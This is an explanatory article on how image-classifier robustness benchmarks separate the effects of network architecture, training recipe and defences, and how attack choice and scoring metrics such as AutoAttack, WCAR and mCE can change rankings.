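# Benchmarks of how network architecture and training affect robustness

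## What is the difference between testing an architecture and testing a defence?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through a series of layers, each a fairly simple numerical operation with adjustable weights. A network's architecture is the set of layers it has and how they connect. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs mostly match the labels of a large set of example images. The training recipe is the set of choices that define this process, including the data, any random alterations of the images (augmentation), the optimiser, the length of training and measures against memorising the examples (regularisation).

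A classifier is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when something disturbs its input. Most robustness benchmarks compare defences, which are methods added to a network to make it resist attack. A smaller group compares networks without defences to measure their intrinsic robustness, which is the robustness that comes from the architecture and the ordinary training recipe.

### The images and the networks

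Nearly all of this work uses one of two public image collections, ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ImageNet is the larger, and the version used in *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on it take far less computation. Results on one may not hold on the other. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) chose ImageNet for *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* partly because earlier work had found its images easier to attack and harder to defend than those of CIFAR.

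Three families of architecture recur in the comparisons. One is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides learned filters across the image. Each filter covers only a few pixels at a time and applies the same weights everywhere. Later layers combine the local patterns that the filters detect into larger ones. AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. VGG networks stack more layers with smaller filters. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, so that very deep networks can train. MobileNets split the filters into operations that need less computation, for use on phones.

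A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Self-attention then recomputes each patch's numbers as a weighted mixture of all the patches, with weights that depend on the image, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer. The original design is called ViT. A later design, Swin, restricts attention to local windows and works at several scales, which makes it more like a CNN. An MLP-Mixer also starts from patches, but instead of self-attention it alternates two small fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). One mixes information across patches, and the other mixes the features within each patch.

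### Three kinds of noise

Adversarial noise is a small change to an image, computed to make a given network err. Take a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and an image $x$ with the correct label $y$. An altered image $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example if

$$f_\theta(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \|x_{adv} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets every value change by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, so a budget allows a larger change to a few pixel values if the rest barely change.

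The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture really shows. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it exactly at scale, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Benchmarks therefore run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might have made the network misclassify more images. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, can be computed exactly.

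Natural noise covers corruptions and shifts that no attacker chose, such as snow. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 types of synthetic corruption, including snow and blur, to ImageNet pictures, each at five severities. Other sets of this kind contain unmodified photographs that happen to be hard to classify.

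System noise comes from differences in software or hardware. For example, if one program shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels and another by copying the nearest one, the network receives slightly different numbers for the same photograph. Croce and colleagues came across this when they extended their benchmark to ImageNet. Different versions of PyTorch changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16% on 5,000 images, or about eight images, and they suspected the resizing code.

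Of the three types of noise, only adversarial noise depends on the network under test. Every classifier in a benchmark is tested on the same images with snow added, but an attacker computes a new perturbation for each classifier, usually from that classifier's gradients. An adversarial score therefore depends on both how robust the network is and how well the attack worked on it.

### Adversarial training, a recipe and a defence

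The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that most increases the loss on each image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to make the loss on those changed images as small as possible. Normal training uses the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

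Neither problem can be solved exactly for a real network, so training alternates between approximate solutions. For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. The optimiser then updates the weights on the resulting images as if they were ordinary data, before moving to the next batch. With the usual ten PGD steps, fine-tuning a classifier takes ten times the normal computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

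The architecture has no symbol of its own in the formula, but it determines which functions the weights can express. Architecture was already a question in one of the founding papers on defences, where Mądry and colleagues found that a network needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

Adversarial training can be classed as part of the training recipe or as a defence, but its purpose makes it better to treat it as a defence. Like augmentation, it changes the training images and leaves the architecture alone. Tang and colleagues accordingly list it among general training techniques, under "training data", next to augmentation and pre-training on a larger dataset. But their survey of earlier work describes it as a way to defend against adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues rank models that use it as defended models. People accept the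 tenfold increase in training computation in order to resist attack, and a network trained this way has a defence added, so its score no longer measures intrinsic robustness. A benchmark can still apply adversarial training to many architectures and compare the results, but it then measures how well each architecture works with that defence.

### RobustBench as the model of a defence benchmark

RobustBench, a leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, is the standard example of a benchmark for defences. They built it because published claims of robustness were unreliable. Many defences had made the usual attacks fail without making the network more robust, and they stopped working as soon as someone designed an attack for them.

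The entry rules follow from that history. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, because most attacks follow the gradient. It must give the same output for the same image every time. It must not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies, because attackers can hardly compute gradients through one. Each entry also needs a public paper describing the method, and its developers must share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. Croce and colleagues concede that the restrictions on models could discourage some lines of research, but accept this in order to get a measurement they can trust.

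The benchmark assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model. It runs AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. The perturbation budgets are fixed at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for ImageNet. A separate leaderboard covers common corruptions. The software also warns the user when the one gradient-free attack succeeds clearly more often than the others, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. A defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy prompted this rule. AutoAttack reduced that figure to 18.50%, and repeated restarts of the gradient-free attack reduced it to 7.40%.

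The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy. Each row lists the paper, clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture, venue, and whether the developers used extra training data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard's four adversarial tracks by July 2026.

The top row of the leaderboard is a good answer to the question of which published model best withstands a given attack. But the leaderboard's design encourages developers to improve everything at once, so the architecture column describes each entry but isn't a controlled experimental variable.

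### Why the ranking does not isolate the architecture

A robustness score can be written as $R(A, T, D)$, where $A$ is the architecture, $T$ the ordinary training recipe and $D$ the defence, if there is one. A test of a defence keeps $A$ and $T$ fixed and compares the scores with and without $D$. A test of an architecture keeps $T$ and $D$ fixed and changes $A$; if there is no defence, it compares intrinsic robustness. Two neighbouring rows on RobustBench may differ in all three, so comparing their scores may not isolate the effect of the architecture or the defence.

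The model tables on the package page of *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, list WideResNet-28-10 many times for CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is 0.00% with normal training and between 54.92% and 67.73% with a defence, depending on the method, the data and other training choices. Defended networks with the same architecture can therefore differ by nearly 13 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two different architectures.

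Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, make the same complaint from the perspective of defence developers. They argue that a gain on leaderboards such as RobustBench may come from a better training algorithm, a more expressive network, a longer schedule or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and that nobody can tell which. They therefore fix the architecture (a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets), the schedule and the augmentation, forbid outside data, and vary only the adversarial training method. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 37.28% with the simplest one-step method and 50.49% with multi-step PGD and averaged weights. An architecture benchmark does the opposite, fixing the training and varying the architecture.

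Filtering the leaderboard for similar defences does not isolate the effect of architecture either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four adversarially trained ImageNet models, all defended against the same perturbation budget of 4/255. The ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with the SGD optimiser, while the ViT, the Swin and the ConvNeXt (a modern CNN) were trained for 300 passes through the data with the AdamW optimiser and stronger augmentation. If the ResNet comes last in such a group, the cause could equally be its architecture or its training recipe.

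It is hard to separate the effect of a defence from that of the architecture by comparing a defended network with the same network undefended. For clean accuracy, Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture for only 90 of the 186 models, and used a related network for another 94. For robust accuracy the comparison is even less informative, because defence benchmarks use budgets so large that undefended networks score at or near zero. Tang and colleagues attacked a normally trained ViT-B/16 and a normally trained MLP-Mixer with a set of attacks. At the largest budget, 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, both networks scored zero. At the smallest, 0.5/255, the ViT scored 22.3% and the Mixer 19.9%. Intrinsic differences between architectures show up only at budgets that would be too small for a useful comparison of defences.

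### Where the question of architecture came from

Su and colleagues were the first to compare adversarial robustness across many ImageNet architectures. They took 18 existing models from seven CNN families, from AlexNet to NASNet, and attacked each on images drawn from a common set of 1,000, excluding those the model already misclassified. They mainly measured distortion, the size of the smallest change their attacks needed to succeed. Attacks on more accurate networks tended to need less distortion. Among the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, distortion was linear in the logarithm of the classification error, and halving the error reduced the $\ell_\infty$ distortion by about 0.02. AlexNet, the least accurate of these models, was the most robust.

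Su and colleagues also concluded that architecture matters more than size, because models of one family had similar robustness even when their sizes differed widely. This is suggestive, but the models came ready-made from different years and developers, and the paper describes no shared training recipe, so similar training within a family could partly explain the result. The paper also contains an early use of the word "intrinsic", which it applies to CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest damaging change without running any particular attack. It uses the word to mean independent of the attack, whereas later benchmarks use it to mean without a defence.

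Tang and colleagues argued in 2021 that existing benchmarks mainly scored defences and left out architecture and general training, even though "slight differences" in these "may override the gains from the defenses". For their benchmark, RobustART, they trained many architectures under aligned settings, meaning the same recipe as far as the networks allow. Croce and colleagues, in explaining their ImageNet rules, also mention that the choice of architecture has a large influence on the final results.

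### Intrinsic robustness always includes a recipe

An untrained architecture has random weights and cannot classify anything. Any measurement of intrinsic robustness therefore depends on both the architecture and its training recipe, $R(A, T)$ with no defence. This matters because different recipes can rank the same architectures differently.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing natural shifts, found ConvNeXt more robust than a baseline ViT of similar size, but less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe. Whether the CNN or the transformer is more robust in this comparison depends on how the transformer was trained. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces early claims about the robustness of vision transformers to a similar confusion, since they were often based on comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller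 CNNs. Tang and colleagues call architecture and training techniques "orthogonal" factors, but the two interact in their results. Switching the optimiser from SGD to AdamW mostly lowered the robustness of ResNets and raised that of some lightweight CNNs.

Robustness results depend on the training recipe even when a benchmark aligns training settings across architectures. Tang and colleagues had to use SGD for most CNNs and AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers, which fail to train with SGD. Liu and colleagues object that aligned settings also produce weaker models than the best available. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tunes the settings separately for each configuration and presents this as an improvement on benchmarks that apply one setting to all. Separate tuning helps somebody choosing a model to use, but both methods have drawbacks for comparing architectures. A common recipe may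 suit one network better than another, while separate tuning shows each network nearer its best but lets the recipes differ again. Under either method, a claim such as "transformers are more robust than CNNs" is incomplete without the training recipe.

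## How do benchmarks isolate the effect of architecture?

A network's robustness score depends on its training recipe as well as its architecture, so a benchmark's conclusions depend on which architectures it pairs with which recipes. Researchers use four main designs: they train every architecture with the same recipe, test the strongest models already available, swap elements between two closely matched networks, or test every network in a defined set.

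### An invented example of interaction

Suppose a benchmark covers two architectures, a CNN and a transformer, and two training recipes, a short one with light augmentation and a long one with heavy augmentation. The robust accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Short recipe, light augmentation | Long recipe, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30% | 34% |
| Transformer | 24% | 40% |

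The CNN leads by 6 points with the short recipe, and the transformer leads by 6 with the long one. Averaged over the two recipes they tie at 32%, which wrongly suggests that the choice of architecture makes no difference. Architecture and recipe interact here, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the transformer's lead under the long recipe and its lead under the short one:

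$$I = (40 - 34) - (24 - 30) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

If the two effects were additive, $I$ would be zero and both recipes would give the same gap. A benchmark could then use any recipe, as long as every network got the same one. With an interaction, the choice of shared recipe affects the comparison. The long recipe adds 16 points to the transformer's score and only 4 to the CNN's, so a benchmark that trains both networks with the short recipe favours the CNN.

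A CNN has a useful assumption built in, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) kept strong augmentation for their transformer because it would otherwise overfit and lose much of its accuracy, but they trained their standard CNN without strong augmentation.

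Now suppose the benchmark uses published models instead, and the CNN was trained with the short recipe and the transformer with the long one. The transformer leads by 10 points, more than under either shared recipe. It is impossible to say how much of this lead comes from the architecture, because the answer depends on which change is made first. Starting from the CNN, changing the recipe first gives 4 points for the recipe and 6 for the architecture, while changing the architecture first gives 16 for the recipe and minus 6 for the architecture.

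### One recipe for every architecture

RobustART comes closest to using one training recipe throughout. Tang and colleagues trained 49 standard architectures from 15 families on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. They used light augmentation and label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100% to discourage overconfidence. They then tested the networks against adversarial, natural and system noise.

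A separate set of experiments covers 11 training techniques, including heavier augmentation, pre-training on more data and adversarial training. For each technique, Tang and colleagues trained a few architectures with and without it and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. Testing every combination of the 11 techniques on all 49 architectures would have required training 100,352 networks. Even the reduced design took about 20 GPU-years, or roughly a week on a thousand graphics processors.

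The on/off tests show what a technique does to those few architectures when it is the only change. They may not predict its effect on another family. In the invented example, the CNN gains 4 points from the long recipe and the transformer gains 16, so testing the CNN alone would underestimate the transformer's gain. The tests also don't show how techniques combine. Bai and colleagues attacked a CNN by placing adversarial patches on the images. Training with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, raised the CNN's accuracy under attack by 11.8 points. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised it by 29.4. Using both raised it by 20.1, less than CutMix alone.

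The alignment in RobustART also has gaps:

- **Optimiser.** Because of the split between SGD and AdamW, every comparison between a typical CNN and a transformer is also a comparison between optimisers.
- **Learning rate.** This is the size of the optimiser's steps, and it differs between networks too. A common value would not make training equal, because AdamW scales the step separately for each weight and SGD does not. Bai and colleagues, for example, started SGD at 0.1 and AdamW at 0.0005.
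- **Input size.** The EfficientNets, a family of CNNs whose larger versions take larger images, do not all use the common input size. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has about 1.8 times as many values for an attacker to change as one of 224 by 224, so the same $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a larger total change.

Training a CNN and a transformer identically would not solve the problem of the optimiser, because whichever recipe a benchmark chose, one network would do badly for reasons that have little to do with how robust it can be. In Bai and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, the CNN's training collapsed with AdamW. The transformer lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy when trained with the CNN's recipe, which used SGD and no strong augmentation.

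Because RobustART aligns training settings, longer training or more data cannot be the reason one family of networks beats another. Comparisons within a family are safer still, because the networks usually share an optimiser as well. But the results hold for a recipe of 100 epochs with light augmentation, which is closer to normal practice for CNNs than for transformers. Bai and colleagues describe 100 epochs as standard for CNNs and say transformers usually train for 300. The short recipe probably lowers transformers' clean accuracy, but RobustART doesn't necessarily understate their robustness, because Su and colleagues found that less accurate networks can be harder to attack.

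### Strong models as found

ARES-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, covers 55 ImageNet models built on 25 architectures, from VGG networks to Swin. Of these models, 24 had normal supervised training, nine had pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images, and three learned first from images without labels (self-supervised learning). The other 19 had adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of those 19 themselves and took seven from other developers. They also collected most of the normally trained models ready-made.

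Their objection to the weaker models that RobustART's aligned settings produce is partly practical, since few people would deploy a network trained with a deliberately plain recipe. It also has scientific merit, because if architecture and training recipe interact, a ranking of plainly trained networks may not hold for the well-trained ones that people use.

Comparing models trained with different recipes confounds the effect of architecture with that of training, and ARES-Bench has this problem even within its groups. Its normally trained ViT-B classifies 75.8% of the clean validation images correctly. DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture but a better training recipe, reached 81.8% when Bai and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs. Neither model used extra data. "Normal training" therefore covers recipes of very different quality, so comparing the ViT with another network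 in that group partly measures how well each was trained.

When Liu and colleagues adversarially trained models themselves, they trained the ResNets with SGD for 95 epochs and the others with a newer recipe for 300 epochs. They credit the newer networks' robustness mainly to modern design features, such as larger filters and fewer normalisation layers, but the newer recipe could also have contributed. ConvNeXt and Swin shared a recipe, so comparing those two gives much better evidence about architecture.

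ARES-Bench is more informative for comparing training methods on the same architecture. It includes five versions of ResNet-50 and four of ViT-B, so readers can directly compare normal training with other methods on one network. It also shows how robust the strongest available version of each architecture is, but RobustART's design is better suited to measuring what the architecture contributes.

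### A matched pair with one ingredient swapped

Bai and colleagues tried to control the comparison more tightly than earlier work, which had used networks of unequal size. They used only two main networks: ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million. After 100 epochs each, their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% and 76.8%. This match is useful because a network cannot keep a correct answer under attack if it was already wrong on the clean image.

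At this stage each network still had its own recipe, and Bai and colleagues then moved ingredients from one to the other. In the tests on natural noise they first gave ResNet-50 the whole DeiT-S recipe, and then tried the parts in turn:

1. They replaced the stepwise reduction of the learning rate with a smooth one. This helped slightly, so they kept it.
2. They replaced SGD with AdamW. This lowered both clean accuracy and robustness, so they went back to SGD.
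3. They tried several combinations of Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, and kept the one that gave the best robustness.

This procedure does not test every combination, so a better recipe for ResNet-50 may exist. But Bai and colleagues chose the final recipe by its results on the same test sets they used for the comparison, which gives ResNet-50 an advantage. DeiT-S still did better on natural noise, so the recipe ingredients they tried are unlikely to explain its lead.

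With adversarial training, some swaps failed altogether. Even DeiT-S's own recipe failed, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the images too hard to learn from. DeiT-S reached about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, and about 44% when Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Strong augmentation also made ResNet-50's adversarial training unstable. Such a failure is weak evidence about an architecture's robustness, since a small change to the schedule may fix it.

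Changing the activation function did work. This is a simple function that a network applies to the outputs of its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp bend at zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S under attack. The activation function is part of the architecture because the trained network still uses it, although Bai and colleagues describe the change as a CNN adopting the transformer's "training recipes". Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a small architectural change can close the gap better than it supports the claim that training alone can.

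How closely the networks match also depends on how long they are trained. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. To restore equal accuracy, Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights, so the networks no longer matched in size.

By comparing a matched pair of networks, researchers can trace a difference to a particular design or training choice, which they usually can't do from a table of 49 networks. But ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and a result for ResNets may not apply to newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt. Bai and colleagues repeated the natural-noise comparison with smaller and larger networks, but only from the same two families.

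### Every network in a search space

Published architectures usually differ in many ways. Swin differs from ViT in its local attention windows, multiple scales and patch size, so comparing the two does not show which difference matters. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by generating architectures systematically from a search space. For example, four design choices with three options each, such as three depths and three filter sizes, give $3^4 = 81$ networks. If researchers train and test all 81 with the same recipe, they can sort them into 27 groups of three networks that differ only in depth. The average difference in robustness within the groups gives the effect of depth, and how much that difference varies between groups shows whether the effect depends on the other choices.

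Testing the whole space also removes the selection bias in published architectures, which were selected for high clean accuracy. It includes robust but less accurate designs that may never have appeared in a paper.

Benchmarks that train every network in a design space normally use the same recipe for all of them, so they don't measure how architecture and recipe interact unless researchers retrain the whole set with another recipe. The results also apply only to the options in the space, so results from CNNs alone don't show how a transformer would perform. Each added choice multiplies the training required. A fifth choice with three options, for example, would raise the number of networks from 81 to 243. The existing exhaustive datasets therefore use small networks and small images. Random variation between training runs will also have helped some networks, so researchers need to retrain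 the top network before relying on its score.

Tang and colleagues used a version of this design that needs less compute in RobustART, sampling 1,200 subnetworks from three supernets. A supernet is a large network trained so that many smaller networks inside it can work with its weights. Sampling makes it possible to study general trends at ImageNet scale, although it can miss the most robust architecture. Sharing weights also adds uncertainty, because a subnetwork trained alone might have learned different weights and had different robustness as a result.

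### Maintenance and later toolkits

A benchmark of architectures goes out of date as new architectures appear. RobustART dates from September 2021, before ConvNeXt, which later became an important test of whether CNNs can match transformers. The RobustART paper includes a maintenance plan dated January 2022. The project page has an open-source toolkit, trained models and a promise of continuing work, but no date or record of updates. It is therefore unclear whether anyone still maintains the website, models and leaderboard, so the 2021 results are best read as a snapshot from that year.

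*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that partly overlaps with RobustART. It implements 27 methods for improving robustness and provides more than 20 trained models. It tests models with AutoAttack and on seven image sets with natural or synthetic shifts. Its inspection tools can display a network's first-layer filters, the image regions that most influence its answer, and the boundaries between classes around a given image. It does not replace RobustART, since it has no tests for system noise and covers only image classification.

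EasyRobust's code is also older than its paper. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to February 2022. As of May 2025, the index listed the last change to the code as 30 June 2024, nine months before the paper appeared.

Mao and colleagues say that their standard settings provide a "clear and fair comparison". That is reasonable for comparing methods on one network, but the toolkit has separate basic recipes for CNNs and vision transformers. The CNNs train for 90 epochs with SGD and only random cropping and flipping. The transformers train for 300 epochs with AdamW, several kinds of strong augmentation, label smoothing and averaged weights. For adversarial training, Mao and colleagues remove some of the transformers' augmentation, but the recipes still differ greatly.

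Comparisons between CNNs in EasyRobust are better controlled. For instance, Mao and colleagues adversarially trained ResNets with and without squeeze-and-excitation modules, which reweight a layer's features according to the image. Adding the modules lowered robust accuracy from 34.9% to 33.56% in ResNet-50 and from 41.04% to 37.18% in ResNet-101, so a component that usually improves clean accuracy seems to have made the networks somewhat less robust.

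When comparing architecture families, the training recipe can matter almost as much as the architecture. Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-S/16 scored 39.20% under AutoAttack, 4.3 points more than their ResNet-50. They also tested a ViT-S/16 that Bai and colleagues had trained with a different recipe. It scored 35.50%, which is 3.7 points lower and eliminates most of the transformer's lead.

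## How is robustness scored, and can the score change the ranking?

A benchmark gives each network a robustness score. Its designers choose the attack or the disturbed images, the size of the disturbance, and how to count errors. Any of these choices can change which of two networks scores higher.

### From FGSM to AutoAttack

The simplest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

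$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the original image. If the slope of the loss changes within the budget, one large step can miss an adversarial example that a more careful search would find. PGD takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Tang and colleagues use 20 steps of $3\epsilon/40$ from a random starting point, so the steps total one and a half times the budget. Liu and colleagues use 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255.

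PGD can miss errors if its step size or loss function is poorly suited to the network. AutoAttack guards against this by running four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between the network's raw class scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

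### Weak attacks and misleading gradients

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and a weak attack can leave it far too high. The size of the error also differs between networks. Liu and colleagues ran three attacks on their adversarially trained networks at 4/255, and these are some of the robust accuracies:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
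| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | 51.6% | 48.8% | 41.0% |
| XCiT-L (a transformer) | 55.7% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| Swin-L | 65.9% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

FGSM overstates the robustness of ResNet-50 by at least 10.4 points and that of Swin-L by at least 3.6. The ResNet-152 with denoising layers beats ResNet-101 under FGSM and PGD but falls behind it under AutoAttack. The gap under AutoAttack is only 12 images out of 1,000, but switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the denoising network's score by 7.8 points and ResNet-101's by only 4.3. The XCiT-L row looks wrong, because PGD's 100 small steps should not do less damage than FGSM's single large one. Either PGD worked badly on this network or the figure is a misprint.

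Misleading gradients are a common reason attacks fail. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 100%, the cross-entropy loss can be almost flat around the image. The computed gradient may then round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow even if a small change to the image would cause an error. Tang and colleagues say that defensive distillation, an early defence, works this way. It changes a setting in the network's final layer, which hides the gradient from the attacker. AutoAttack includes Square Attack largely to catch such cases.

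Undefended networks can have a similar problem. Tang and colleagues report that label smoothing raised an MLP-Mixer's score under PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. Their standard recipe includes label smoothing, but the Mixer trained with that recipe scored only 0.1% when they combined all their attacks at the middle budgets. The comparison isn't exact because some of those attacks use other norms, but most of the apparent gain disappears under the combined attacks.

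### Which images count

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the network classifies clean image $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $r_i(a)$ be 1 if it also gives the right answer after attack $a$. With $N$ test images, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, r_i(a).$$

RobustART's adversarial robustness score (AR) has the same numerator, but divides by the number of images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

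$$\mathrm{AR}(a) = \frac{\sum_i c_i \, r_i(a)}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by AR.

Tang and colleagues also combine a set $\mathbb{A}$ of nine attacks into worst-case attack robustness (WCAR), which requires the network to withstand every attack on the same image:

$$\mathrm{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i \prod_{a \in \mathbb{A}} r_i(a)}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The product matters because attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each defeat a different half of the images, the average AR is 50% but WCAR is zero. In practice, a WideResNet-101-2 scored 36.6% under PGD at 0.5/255 but 9.6% under all the attacks at their smallest budgets. WCAR is still an upper bound on true robustness, because attacks outside the set of nine could defeat more images. Tang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, but that holds only for the nine attacks.

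WCAR is measured at three budgets for each norm. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, the $\ell_2$ budgets are 0.5, 2 and 8, and the $\ell_1$ budgets, which cap the sum of all the changes, are 100, 400 and 1,600. These values come from the paper's appendix; its main text prints the $\ell_2$ values as $\ell_1$ budgets. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing every one by 0.5/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.76 and an $\ell_1$ size of about 295, so the smallest budgets are roughly comparable in total size. However, an $\ell_1$ attacker may concentrate the change, for instance by switching 100 values from zero to full brightness.

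Dividing a score by all images rather than only the correctly classified ones can change the conclusion, as four networks from RobustART show. The "tuned" recipe was designed for vision transformers and uses heavier augmentation. For the network in the last row, half of each training batch was also adversarial, with a budget of 0.5/255. The final column is clean accuracy multiplied by WCAR.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | WCAR, smallest budgets | Share of all images kept |
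|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard recipe | 66.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Mixer-B/16, standard recipe | 62.6% | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| ViT-B/16, tuned recipe | 75.1% | 18.7% | 14.0% |
| ViT-B/16, tuned recipe, half adversarial | 74.7% | 75.8% | 56.6% |

The tuned recipe seems to make the undefended ViT 3.6 points less robust by WCAR. The loss is only 0.8 points as a share of all images, because the tuned network starts with more correct answers. The ranking of the Mixer and the tuned ViT also depends on the score. The Mixer leads by 1.2 points on WCAR but trails by 1.6 points on the share of all images.

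In the last row, WCAR (75.8%) is higher than clean accuracy (74.7%) because WCAR is a percentage of only the images that the network classified correctly when clean. Robust accuracy is a percentage of all images, and it cannot exceed clean accuracy because an image that the network misclassifies when clean cannot count as robust.

Robust accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants to know how often a network will be right under attack. AR is meant to separate sensitivity to attack from ordinary accuracy, but does so imperfectly because it tests each network on a different set of images. A less accurate network has probably already failed on the hard images, so it is tested on easier ones, which tends to favour it. Computing AR only on images that both networks classify correctly would make a comparison between them fairer.

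### Scores and test sets for natural noise

Scoring natural noise is simpler, because no attack can fail. The main difficulty is that some corruptions are much harder than others. The usual score for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), therefore compares each network with AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

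$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Both RobustART and ARES-Bench report $1 - \mathrm{mCE}$, so that higher is better.

$1 - \mathrm{mCE}$ measures error relative to AlexNet's, so it is not the network's accuracy. Suppose there were only two corruptions, with AlexNet error rates of 50% and 90%. A network with error rates of 25% and 72% would have corruption errors of 0.5 and 0.8, so $1 - \mathrm{mCE}$ would be 35%, although the network classifies 51.5% of the corrupted images correctly. Reducing the network's error rate by one percentage point on the easier corruption would also improve the score almost twice as much as the same reduction on the harder one.

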